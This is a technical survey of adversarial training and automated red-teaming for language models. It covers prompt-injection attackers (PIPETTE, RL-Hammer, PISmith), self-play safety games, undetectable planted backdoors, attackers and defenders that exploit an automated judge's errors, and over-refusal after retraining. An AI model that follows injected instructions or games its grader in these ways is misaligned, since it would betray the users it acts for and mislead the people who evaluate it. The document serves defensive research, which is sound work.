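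Pan uses the moving average of the weights as a backup. If accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Two of four CIFAR10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none of four did with it. The networks trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

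As Pan notes, four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also works only if the average it returns to is robust. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting to it did not help. In one run without the reset, PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out pictures while robustness on the test set disappeared, so the check would have missed the failure.

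Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a single-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack still failing after the researcher removes the limit on how much it can change the input. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that shows none of these signs may still have hidden gradients.

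### Failures that no efficient attacker can find

Some failures would also escape better attack programs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant failures that no efficient algorithm can detect. One construction uses a digital signature scheme, so triggering the failure without the trainer's secret key would require forging a signature. The trainer has to build in such a failure deliberately, however, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary adversarial training would produce one by accident.

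## Attackers that keep missing some kinds of failure

Even if training doesn't weaken the attacker, the attacker may find some kinds of failure in almost every round and others hardly ever. A small model of this uneven coverage shows how much failure can remain after the attacks have almost stopped succeeding.

### Failure kinds and how often the attacker finds them

Suppose a model has K kinds of failure. Kind i accounts for a share w_i of the total harm, and the attacker finds it with probability q_i in each round. Retraining then fixes every kind found in that round. Kind i survives t rounds with probability (1 − q_i)^t, so the expected share of the harm that remains is

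$$R(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,(1-q_i)^t$$

The table compares three attackers on a model whose failure kinds all have equal weight. Each attacker finds 25.5% of the kinds in the first round, on average:

| Rounds | Every kind at q = 0.255 | Half at 0.5, half at 0.01 | Half at 0.51, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 18.3% | 50.0% |
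| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 50.0% |

All three attackers have the same expected results after one round. After ten, the first has removed almost everything, while the other two have removed only about half. The first attacker needs 11 rounds to get down to 5% and the second needs 230. The third never gets there, because a kind with q = 0 never declines. With equal weights, any unevenness slows progress because (1 − q)^t is a convex function of q, so raising q for an easy kind doesn't make up for lowering it by the same amount for a hard kind.

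The attacker's own results are a misleading guide to how many kinds of failure remain. If there are 100 kinds, the second attacker finds 25.5 new ones on average in round 1 and 0.5 in round 10, a 98% drop. Yet about 46 kinds still remain at the start of round 10.

The formula assumes that each q_i stays the same from round to round and that the rounds are independent. It also assumes that one discovery permanently fixes a whole kind of failure, without creating new failures or affecting the other kinds. A "kind" must therefore be a group of failures that a single repair covers. If retraining on one attack protects only against close rewordings of it, K is much larger than the number of broad attack types. The collapses in single-step training violate the assumption that q_i stays the same, because training itself lowered the attacker's chance of finding a failure.

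### A bound that needs no discovery rates

Nobody knows the values of q_i for a real model. Software engineers similarly don't know how often each bug will cause a failure, and Bishop and Bloomfield derive a bound that doesn't require those rates in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They assume that a program has K faults, that fault i causes failures at a constant rate λ_i while the program is in use, and that engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. They also assume that correcting one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others.

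Fault i survives a usage time t with probability e^(−λ_i t). If it survives, it adds λ_i to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution is

$$\lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}\ \le\ \frac{1}{e\,t}$$

The left side is largest when λ_i = 1/t. Engineers have almost certainly removed any fault with a much higher rate, and a fault with a much lower rate rarely causes failures. Adding up the K faults gives an expected failure rate of at most K/(et), whatever the individual rates are. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) proves the equivalent bound for separate tests, which is that after T tests, the chance that the next one fails is below K/(eT). With 100 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.37%.

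The bound still depends on K, the number of kinds of failure. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in ordinary software from the length of its code, but it is unclear how to count the kinds of failure in a language model.

The bound is exact only if every fault has a rate of 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about 4.2 times lower than the bound. They checked the bound by running random inputs on three programs with 31 known faults in total. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and the one that fell far short came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites evidence that the failure rates of software faults follow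 a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. This distribution can include both very high and very low rates, so uneven coverage would be normal for software testing. Bishop and Bloomfield use the distribution to derive a less pessimistic bound.

In the example with 100 kinds of failure, the attacker with rates of 0.5 and 0.01 finds an average of 0.18 new kinds in round 101. This is within the bound of 0.37, but 18 kinds remain. The bound is low because it weights each kind by how often this attacker finds it, while R(t) weights it by the harm it can do.

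### A new attacker or an imperfect fix

If a second attacker finds kind i with probability r_i, that kind's expected contribution after T tests by the first attacker is r_i(1 − q_i)^T. This contribution has no useful upper bound, because it stays at r_i for every T when q_i = 0. Suppose the first attacker never finds one particular kind out of the 100, but the second finds it on half its attempts. After 10,000 tests, the bound for the first attacker is 0.37%, but the second still succeeds at least half the time.

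Bishop studied this problem in a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Inputs drawn mostly from the middle of the range never reached 6 of the 140 code segments that could run. A fault in one of those segments could cause a failure every time the segment runs, so the fault resembles a kind of failure with q = 0. Bishop adjusted the bound for new inputs by comparing how often each segment runs before and after the change. Switching from mostly central inputs to mostly extreme ones multiplied the bound by 346, while the reverse switch multiplied it by only 6.

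In a simulation with 12 known faults, the failure rate rose sharply when the inputs changed from mostly central to evenly spread, but it stayed below the adjusted bound. The adjustment assumes that each fault sits in one code segment, which has no obvious counterpart in a neural network.

Imperfect fixes also weaken the bound, some more than others. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if engineers need to see d failures before they correct a fault, the bound becomes Kd/(et). With d = 10, the 0.37% in the example becomes 3.7%. If a correction introduces a new fault at time t_c, that fault contributes at most 1/(e(t − t_c)), which is close to 1/(et) once t is much larger than t_c. They conclude that faulty corrections matter little in the long run, but this holds only if the faulty corrections stop. If every fix introduced another fault that was just as easy to trigger, the failure rate would never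 fall.

In adversarial training, a later update may also undo an earlier fix. Suppose each fixed kind of failure returns with probability 0.01 per round. In the long run, a kind with discovery rate q is then present in a fraction 0.01/(q + 0.01) of rounds, which is 2% for q = 0.5 and 50% for q = 0.01. If half of the 100 kinds have each rate, about 26% remain on average however long training lasts. The attacker continues to find about 0.74 kinds per round, whereas the bound K/(et) would fall towards zero.

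### When the more successful attacker gives worse training data

The attacker that succeeds most often may not produce the best training data if attackers cover different kinds of failure. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language-model agent reads while working for a user. It compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections and rewarded whenever the agent carries out the attacker's task.

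Each attacker trained for 250 steps against a fixed agent on 560 pairs of tasks, one from the user and one from the attacker. The researchers saved every successful injection and retrained the agent on them. In some runs, they used supervised training, in which the agent learns to take the actions it would take without the injection. In others, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

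They then tested each retrained agent on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks that had played no part in training. One used fixed injections, and the other two rewrote their injections in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 250 and 248 attempts per task. The table also includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that the researchers built as a remedy. The retraining rows give the highest success rate among the three test attacks:

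| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| After reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| After supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Successful injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
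| After reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| After supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke about twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the agent more vulnerable than training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave the worse result in both Llama settings, and gave the better result only in supervised training on Qwen3-4B.

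With 40 test tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference between the two attackers is eight tasks, and the others are one or two. If the two Qwen3-4B agents were equally robust and the results were independent, chance would produce a difference of eight or more about one time in ten. The researchers also picked tasks on which fixed attacks already worked against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate success across the whole benchmark. They call the highest of the three rates "worst-case", but other attacks could succeed more often.

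The experiment is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's data is worse than RL-Hammer's. It is better evidence that breaking more training tasks does not reliably make the agent more robust, since doubling the share of broken tasks brought no consistent gain.

### Measuring which strategies an attacker has found

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers reused a few strategies on many tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards repeating a strategy as much as discovering a new one, so it raises the probability of whatever already works. In the coverage model, this would raise q for the easy kinds of failure and lower it for the rest.

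Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these act on the wording of attacks. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding text that differed from other attacks, and found that the attacker could earn the reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. PISmith has a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once attacks start to succeed often.

To measure strategies instead, the PIPETTE team had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task. They converted each description into a vector of numbers and used dictionary learning to summarise the vectors with 32 basic patterns. Given the vector x for a new injection, their program looks for a small set of patterns that nearly reproduces it:

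$$\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-D\gamma\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of D are the 32 patterns, and γ lists how much of each to use. The first term measures the error, and the second favours using few patterns. A grading model then reads the descriptions of the most heavily used patterns and rates how fully those patterns explain the injection. The rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a reworded version of a known strategy and close to 0 for a new one.

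The team tracked how well each attacker's growing collection explained the fixed attacks from the later test. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 steps. A growing collection cannot lose strategies, so the downward drift must come from the measure. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies dominate when the dictionary is fitted, which leaves less room for rare ones. They had not checked the grading model against human judgements.

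PIPETTE-Red gives the attacker an extra reward equal to 1 minus this score, but only if the injection succeeds. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old descriptions, so the attacker can't earn the extra reward by returning to an earlier strategy. Its collection reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models.

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. PIPETTE-Red also broke the most tasks and collected the most injections, so coverage might not explain the whole improvement. The closest comparison is with PISmith on Qwen3-4B, where the two attackers broke nearly the same share of training tasks. The highest attack success rate after reinforcement learning was 20.0% with PIPETTE-Red's data and 47.5% with PISmith's, but PIPETTE-Red had still collected 16% more injections and sampled tasks differently. The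 researchers don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause.

They combined this attacker with an improved retraining method and tested the whole system against the two attacks that adapt to the agent, a tree search and a genetic search. On the same 40 tasks, the success rates were:

| Agent | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
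| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Both searches relied on an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model or more attempts might succeed more often. PIPETTE also makes only one pass, aiming all its attacks at the original agent. He and colleagues note that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining. A second pass might be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets too few rewards to learn from.

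### Other ways to reward variety

A developer can also discourage an attacker from repeating itself by fixing the easy failures while the attacker is still learning. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically retrains the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, so those attacks stop earning rewards.

They also restart the attacker from its original weights each time so that it doesn't keep using its old strategies. The final defender trains on the attacks from all rounds, because it can forget earlier defenses if a developer discards old attacks.

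Yun and colleagues added this procedure to an attacker based on GFlowNets, which try to sample many high-reward attacks instead of only the best one. They then trained one defender on attacks from the original attacker and another on attacks from the new one. The new attacker succeeded on 31.28% of attempts against the first defender, while the original attacker succeeded on 0.07% against the second. This suggests that the new attacks cover nearly everything the old ones do, as well as failures the old ones miss. The retraining took 78 minutes, on top of 22 hours and 34 minutes for the attacker.

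The variety of the attacks stopped growing after about five rounds. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of failure. But under the coverage model, variety would also level off if every remaining kind had a q close to zero, so a developer can't tell from the plateau whether any kinds remain.

They also found that a common measure of variety, the average distance between vector representations of the prompts, can mislead. The original GFlowNet attacker scored fairly well on this measure even though many of its prompts asked for help finding someone's home address. They therefore added a measure based on the category of harm, which detects when an attacker stays within one category but can't detect failures that fit none of the categories.

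Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, build variety into the attacker's instructions. A language model first writes thousands of different goals, each with its own test for success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more when an attempt differs from its earlier ones. To compare tactics rather than topics, one version removes the part of each prompt's vector that reflects the goal. The table gives results for attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe answers, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

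| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded only for success worked almost every time but produced nearly identical attacks. In the coverage model, its q would be close to 1 for one kind of failure and close to 0 for most others. Attacks with much more varied styles succeeded 17 percentage points less often. The results varied considerably between training runs, and Beutel and colleagues did not retrain a defender, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness the extra variety would add. OpenAI used several defenders to train GPT-Red, which is another way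 to expose an attacker to different weaknesses.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods rely on an automatic judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and its mistakes affect both the attacker and the defender. False alarms become a larger problem as the defender improves. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If attacks succeed 30% of the time, about 95% of the flagged answers are real failures. If the success rate falls to 1%, only 31% are real, and at 0.1%, only 4% are. Most updates would then be based on harmless answers.

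The attacker can make this worse, because a prompt that triggers a false alarm earns the same reward as one that causes a real failure. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may learn to exploit the grader instead of the model under attack. They saw a related problem in their experiment on unsafe answers, where the reward combined a general content filter with a specific test for each goal. The attackers that made several attempts succeeded about 80 to 90% of the time according to the filter, but only 3% according to the specific tests. They had learned to satisfy the filter, mostly without achieving their assigned goals. Beutel and colleagues saw some anecdotal signs that narrower tests reduce this exploitation, but they describe the problem as open.

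A defender trained on false alarms may learn to refuse harmless requests, since a refusal rarely looks like a failure. A judge that checks only whether the attack succeeded would score this as progress. For example, He et al. tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious text before the agent can use it. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the success rate of one attack from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks under attack, down from 31.90% without the filter.

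Retraining can similarly make an agent worse at ordinary tasks even when the judge also checks the user's task. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. The PIPETTE team suggests that such training can teach an agent to give up whenever it reads something that resembles an instruction. Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole task has another weakness, because an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the attacker.

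Their retraining method therefore gives feedback on each token. It compares the token's probability if the agent were told to ignore the injection with its probability if the agent were told to follow the injection. The agent also learns to check whether the text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.24% of ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95%, up from 61.86% before any retraining.

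Missed failures are harder to notice because they aren't recorded in the training data. If the judge misses a share m of the failures of some kind, the chance of finding and fixing that kind in a round falls from q to q(1 − m). For a kind that the attacker triggers in half the rounds, a judge that misses 98% of the failures lowers this chance from 0.5 to 0.01. If the judge misses all of them, that kind of failure never declines, however often the attacker succeeds. In the software bound, a judge that notices one failure in ten makes the limit ten times higher, as if each correction required ten failures.

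Using the same judge for training and for the final test hides the harmful answers that the judge misses. Yun and colleagues used one classifier, Llama Guard 2, both to reward the attacker and to measure the defender's success. Their defenders resisted an average of 99.71% of attacks by this measure, but it counts any harmful answer that the classifier misses as a successful defence. They also trained an attacker with a different classifier and again found varied attacks. This makes it less likely that the method depends on one classifier's quirks, but it can't reveal harmful answers that both classifiers miss. To find those, people or a judge that makes different mistakes would need to check a sample of the answers that the original judge passed.

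## The equilibrium argument for training by self-play

If an attacker never finds some kind of failure, training leaves that failure in the model however many rounds it runs. Liu and colleagues offer a theorem about Self-RedTeam, their self-play method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. If self-play ever brings the two roles to a Nash equilibrium, the reward model that scores the game would rate the defender's response to every possible prompt as safe, including prompts nobody has tried.

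### The proof

The attacker chooses a prompt and the defender responds. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. Write V for the average score at the equilibrium and r(y) for the score of the defender's response to a prompt y. Then for every y,

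$$r(y)\ \ge\ V\ \ge\ 0$$

V cannot be negative, because the defender could then do better by refusing everything. r(y) also cannot be below V for any prompt y, because the attacker could then do better by sending y every time. An unsafe response to y would make r(y) equal to −1, which is below V, so no prompt produces one.

The proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their responses. The score r(y) is then an average, and an average of 0 can include many failures. Suppose only two prompts exist. The best response to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0. Prompt B has a helpful, safe response that scores 1 and an unsafe one that scores −1. The attacker always sends A, which the defender refuses, but the defender would choose between the two responses to B with equal probability. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium,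 yet half of all responses to B would be unsafe.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, exclude such cases by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their theorem states that if every prompt has some safe response, every response the defender might sample at such an equilibrium is safe. The argument does not depend on the attacker, because an optimal defender uses only the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, and these score at least as well as a refusal. Requiring an optimal response to every prompt therefore already assumes most of the conclusion.

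### Close to an equilibrium

Real training could at best come close to an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues do not work out this case, but the 2ε bound for approximate equilibria applies to it. The defender can guarantee a score of at least 0 by refusing everything, so if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, r(y) is at least −2ε for every prompt.

If the defender always gives the same response to a prompt, r(y) is either −1 or at least 0. Any ε below 0.5 then rules out unsafe responses altogether. With sampling, let p be the chance of an unsafe response to y, and let s be the highest score of any safe response to it. Then

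$$p\ \le\ \frac{s+2\varepsilon}{1+s}$$

When a refusal is the best safe response, s is 0 and p is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, up to 2% of responses to a prompt could be unsafe, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have up to an 87% chance of success. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require an ε of about 0.000005. If s is 1, the bound on p is never below 50%.

The score of Self-RedTeam's attacker is also an average over many requests. Liu and colleagues set aside about 6,500 harmful requests for rewriting. Even if refusal is the best response to all of them, 130 of them could still have a rewritten version that works every time with an ε of 0.01.

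### Reaching an equilibrium and recognising it

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. The theorem therefore gives no convergence rate. Simultaneous gradient updates can cycle instead of converging. Liu and colleagues stopped their runs after 200 training steps.

The theorems for finite games would give a rate only if the attacker could keep a separate weight for each of the roughly 10^102 ways to add 20 tokens to a request. If it could, and the defender also found a best response in every round, multiplicative weights would bring the average of the defender's strategies within 0.05 of the lowest possible worst-case loss in about 47,000 rounds.

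Checking for an equilibrium is as hard as finding the worst prompt, because it requires measuring the attacker gap, which is the most the attacker could gain by changing its strategy. Only a perfect attacker can measure this gap exactly. A developer who could show that the gap was close to zero would not need the theorem, because the attacked loss would already be close to the worst-case loss.

It is much easier to show that a model has not reached an equilibrium, since a single prompt that works is enough. Late in training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless responses in nearly all games. Liu and colleagues then tested the finished models with two attacks from outside the game. In PAIR, a language model refines its prompt after each response, and AutoDAN improves prompts by a genetic search. The figures are success rates on harmful test requests:

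| Model | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% |

Self-play made every model harder to break, but none reached an equilibrium that covers all prompts. The tests used a different judge from the one used in training, so the training judge might have passed some of the responses that the test judge failed, though probably not all.

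Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of one training run against each other on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and concluded that the game gradually stabilised at an equilibrium. However, the test included only attackers from the defender's own run. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack from outside that run, succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests against their trained Qwen2.5-7B, down from 75.0% before training.

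The choice of score can also change whether the attacker seems to be improving. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of training, but its score on StrongREJECT, which also measures how useful the harmful answers are, fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

### The prompts an attacker can write

The proof lets the attacker switch to any prompt at all, but a trained attacker mostly repeats what has earned it rewards. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained by self-play with one trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each by their main tactic, using a list of 35:

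| | Changing defender | Fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The effective number of tactics is how many equally common tactics would give the same spread. Against the fixed defender, the attacker nearly always hid the request inside a detailed story. A changing defender discourages such repetition, as does the periodic retraining that Yun and colleagues used.

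Even so, five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacks. By one measure, the attacks were only about 4% more varied in meaning than those of the same model before training. Self-play may therefore mostly have prevented a loss of variety. It may not always do even that, since Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO tends to make the attacker's prompts less varied.

Another problem is that Self-RedTeam's two players share one set of weights, so an update can change both, while the equilibrium condition considers one player at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's earlier safety training carried over to the attacker role, and the attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks that Liu and colleagues sampled. On the Qwen models, it refused about 0.1% or fewer. Such refusals can make training look settled when the attacker has only stopped writing attacks.

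Wen and colleagues use separate models for the two roles, as do Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) in AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe to deploy.

AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so training protects the defender less against unreadable attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, training cut PAIR's success rate on HarmBench from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of a gradient-guided attack that produces unreadable strings fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame's own attacker still succeeded on 11.3% of requests when given ten tries at each.

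Liu and colleagues' training game also did not include attacks spread over a whole conversation. One such attack, X-Teaming, succeeded on 88% of 50 requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 80% after self-play.

### When the reward model is wrong

The guarantee does not cover harmful responses that the reward model misses. Three teams have tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training. Liu and colleagues scored most of their tests with WildGuard, the judge they had used in training, while Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard and Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o. All three used fixed sets of attacks. WildJailbreak disguises harmful requests, and DAN tells the model to play a character without rules:

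| Tested by | WildJailbreak | HarmBench attacks | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% → 44.2% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 32.7% → 32.3% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

All three teams found a clear improvement on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, but only Liu and colleagues found one on DAN. The judge may explain this difference, but the teams could also have used different saved versions of the model or different prompt formats.

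The results for MAGIC are more worrying. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for training and for most of their tests. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on plain HarmBench requests, with no attack added, fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%, about seven times the rate Qwen3Guard gave for the trained model. A defender that had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes would produce this pattern, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

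Liu and colleagues have some evidence against such exploitation in their own method. They trained one model with Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard. That model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard itself.

Paulus and colleagues try to make the judge harder to exploit by having it compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately. When the judge scored responses separately instead, AdvGame's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%.

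### Extra rewards and the zero-sum assumption

Self-RedTeam also rewards both players for using the right format and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites, so one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use. The rest of the game stays zero-sum, and the guarantee covers every attacker within the limits. Actual training uses penalties rather than strict limits, so the argument holds only approximately unless the penalties are very large.

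But one of the limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the defender the proof relies on, one that refuses everything. The scores used in training cause a related problem, because the defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. If the amounts are equal, a harmful response to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as refusing that prompt, so a score of 0 or more no longer means that the response is safe.

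The proof can be repaired by comparing the defender with one that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely. This alternative gets the highest possible score on every prompt, so V must equal that score at an equilibrium. Every sampled response must then get that score too, which rules out harmful responses. The repaired theorem requires a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without error, which is much harder than being able to refuse.

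AdvGame deliberately uses a game that is not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, so they instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or avoid answering harmless ones. The proof by Liu and colleagues does not cover this game.

### A unique equilibrium, but only in a table

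Paulus and colleagues prove that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if both players' strategies are tabular, meaning that training can adjust the probability of every response to every prompt separately. Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from its starting model. For a prompt x, the defender's best strategy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

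Here π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of the response y, R is the defender's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the problem strongly concave, so it has a single solution.

It also means that unsafe responses never disappear completely. Suppose the starting model gives an unsafe response half the time, and safe ones score 1 point higher. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the equilibrium defender still gives an unsafe response about 0.0045% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 independent attempts would have a 36% chance of getting one. If the scores differ by only 0.3, the failure rate is 4.7%. Liu and colleagues also use a penalty of this kind in training, but they omit it from their theorem.

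A table has a separate entry for each prompt, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Changing the weights to improve one response changes others, and the problem is no longer concave in the weights. The attacker's choices also determine which prompts the network handles best. With a table, the defender could in principle reach the solution by practising on any attacker that sends each prompt some of the time, because each prompt has its own best response.

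The proof also assumes that the defender has access to the original request, but in practice the defender receives only the attacker's rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that it has to infer the missing information from that prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful request or a harmless one, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

One version of AdvGame is based on Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the players' latest strategies are proven to converge to an equilibrium, but that proof also covers only strategies stored as tables. AdvGame replaces exact updates with gradient steps and uses the players' current strategies in place of the unknown equilibrium ones. It generates its training games with a moving average of the weights. Without the average, the failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

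### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Liu and colleagues argue that freezing either player removes the guarantee, because the players can no longer reach an equilibrium by adapting to each other. They mainly compare self-play with training a defender on a fixed set of prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, training on fixed prompts lowered the failure rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. On DAN, the two methods did about equally well, with failure rates of 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play also had 50% more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

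The other two teams ran a closer test by freezing the attacker model while the defender trained. All the results are for Qwen2.5-7B. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Method and test | Before training | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC: WildJailbreak failures | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| MAGIC: XSTest questions answered | 94.0% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
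| AdvGame: WildJailbreak failures | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame: HarmBench failures | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvGame: DAN failures | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

In AdvGame, the learning attacker halved the failures on WildJailbreak. In MAGIC, the frozen attacker led to fewer failures, but the defender also refused many more harmless questions. The results may differ because MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned 20 rewriting strategies, while AdvGame's had learned only to produce the right format. A frozen attacker with enough variety may provide much of the protection, which would fit the tabular analysis. OpenAI made a similar comparison while developing GPT-Red and favours self-play as the more scalable approach.

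A learning attacker does not always prevent excessive refusals either. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame cut the failure rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of the benchmark's harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the weaker Llama attacker produced too few harmless prompts that look like attacks, so the defender got little practice answering them.

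## How fast attack success has fallen in language models

No theorem predicts how fast attack success falls when developers train a language model in rounds, so they have to measure it. If an attack succeeds in a share p₀ of tests before training and pₙ after n rounds, the average factor per round is

$$f=\left(\frac{p_n}{p_0}\right)^{1/n}$$

A factor of 0.6 means each round leaves 60% of the failures present before it. The rate of decline depends heavily on the attacker. Attack success usually falls faster for an attacker who repeats the same prompts after every round than for one who keeps learning.

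### Fixed prompts and learning attackers

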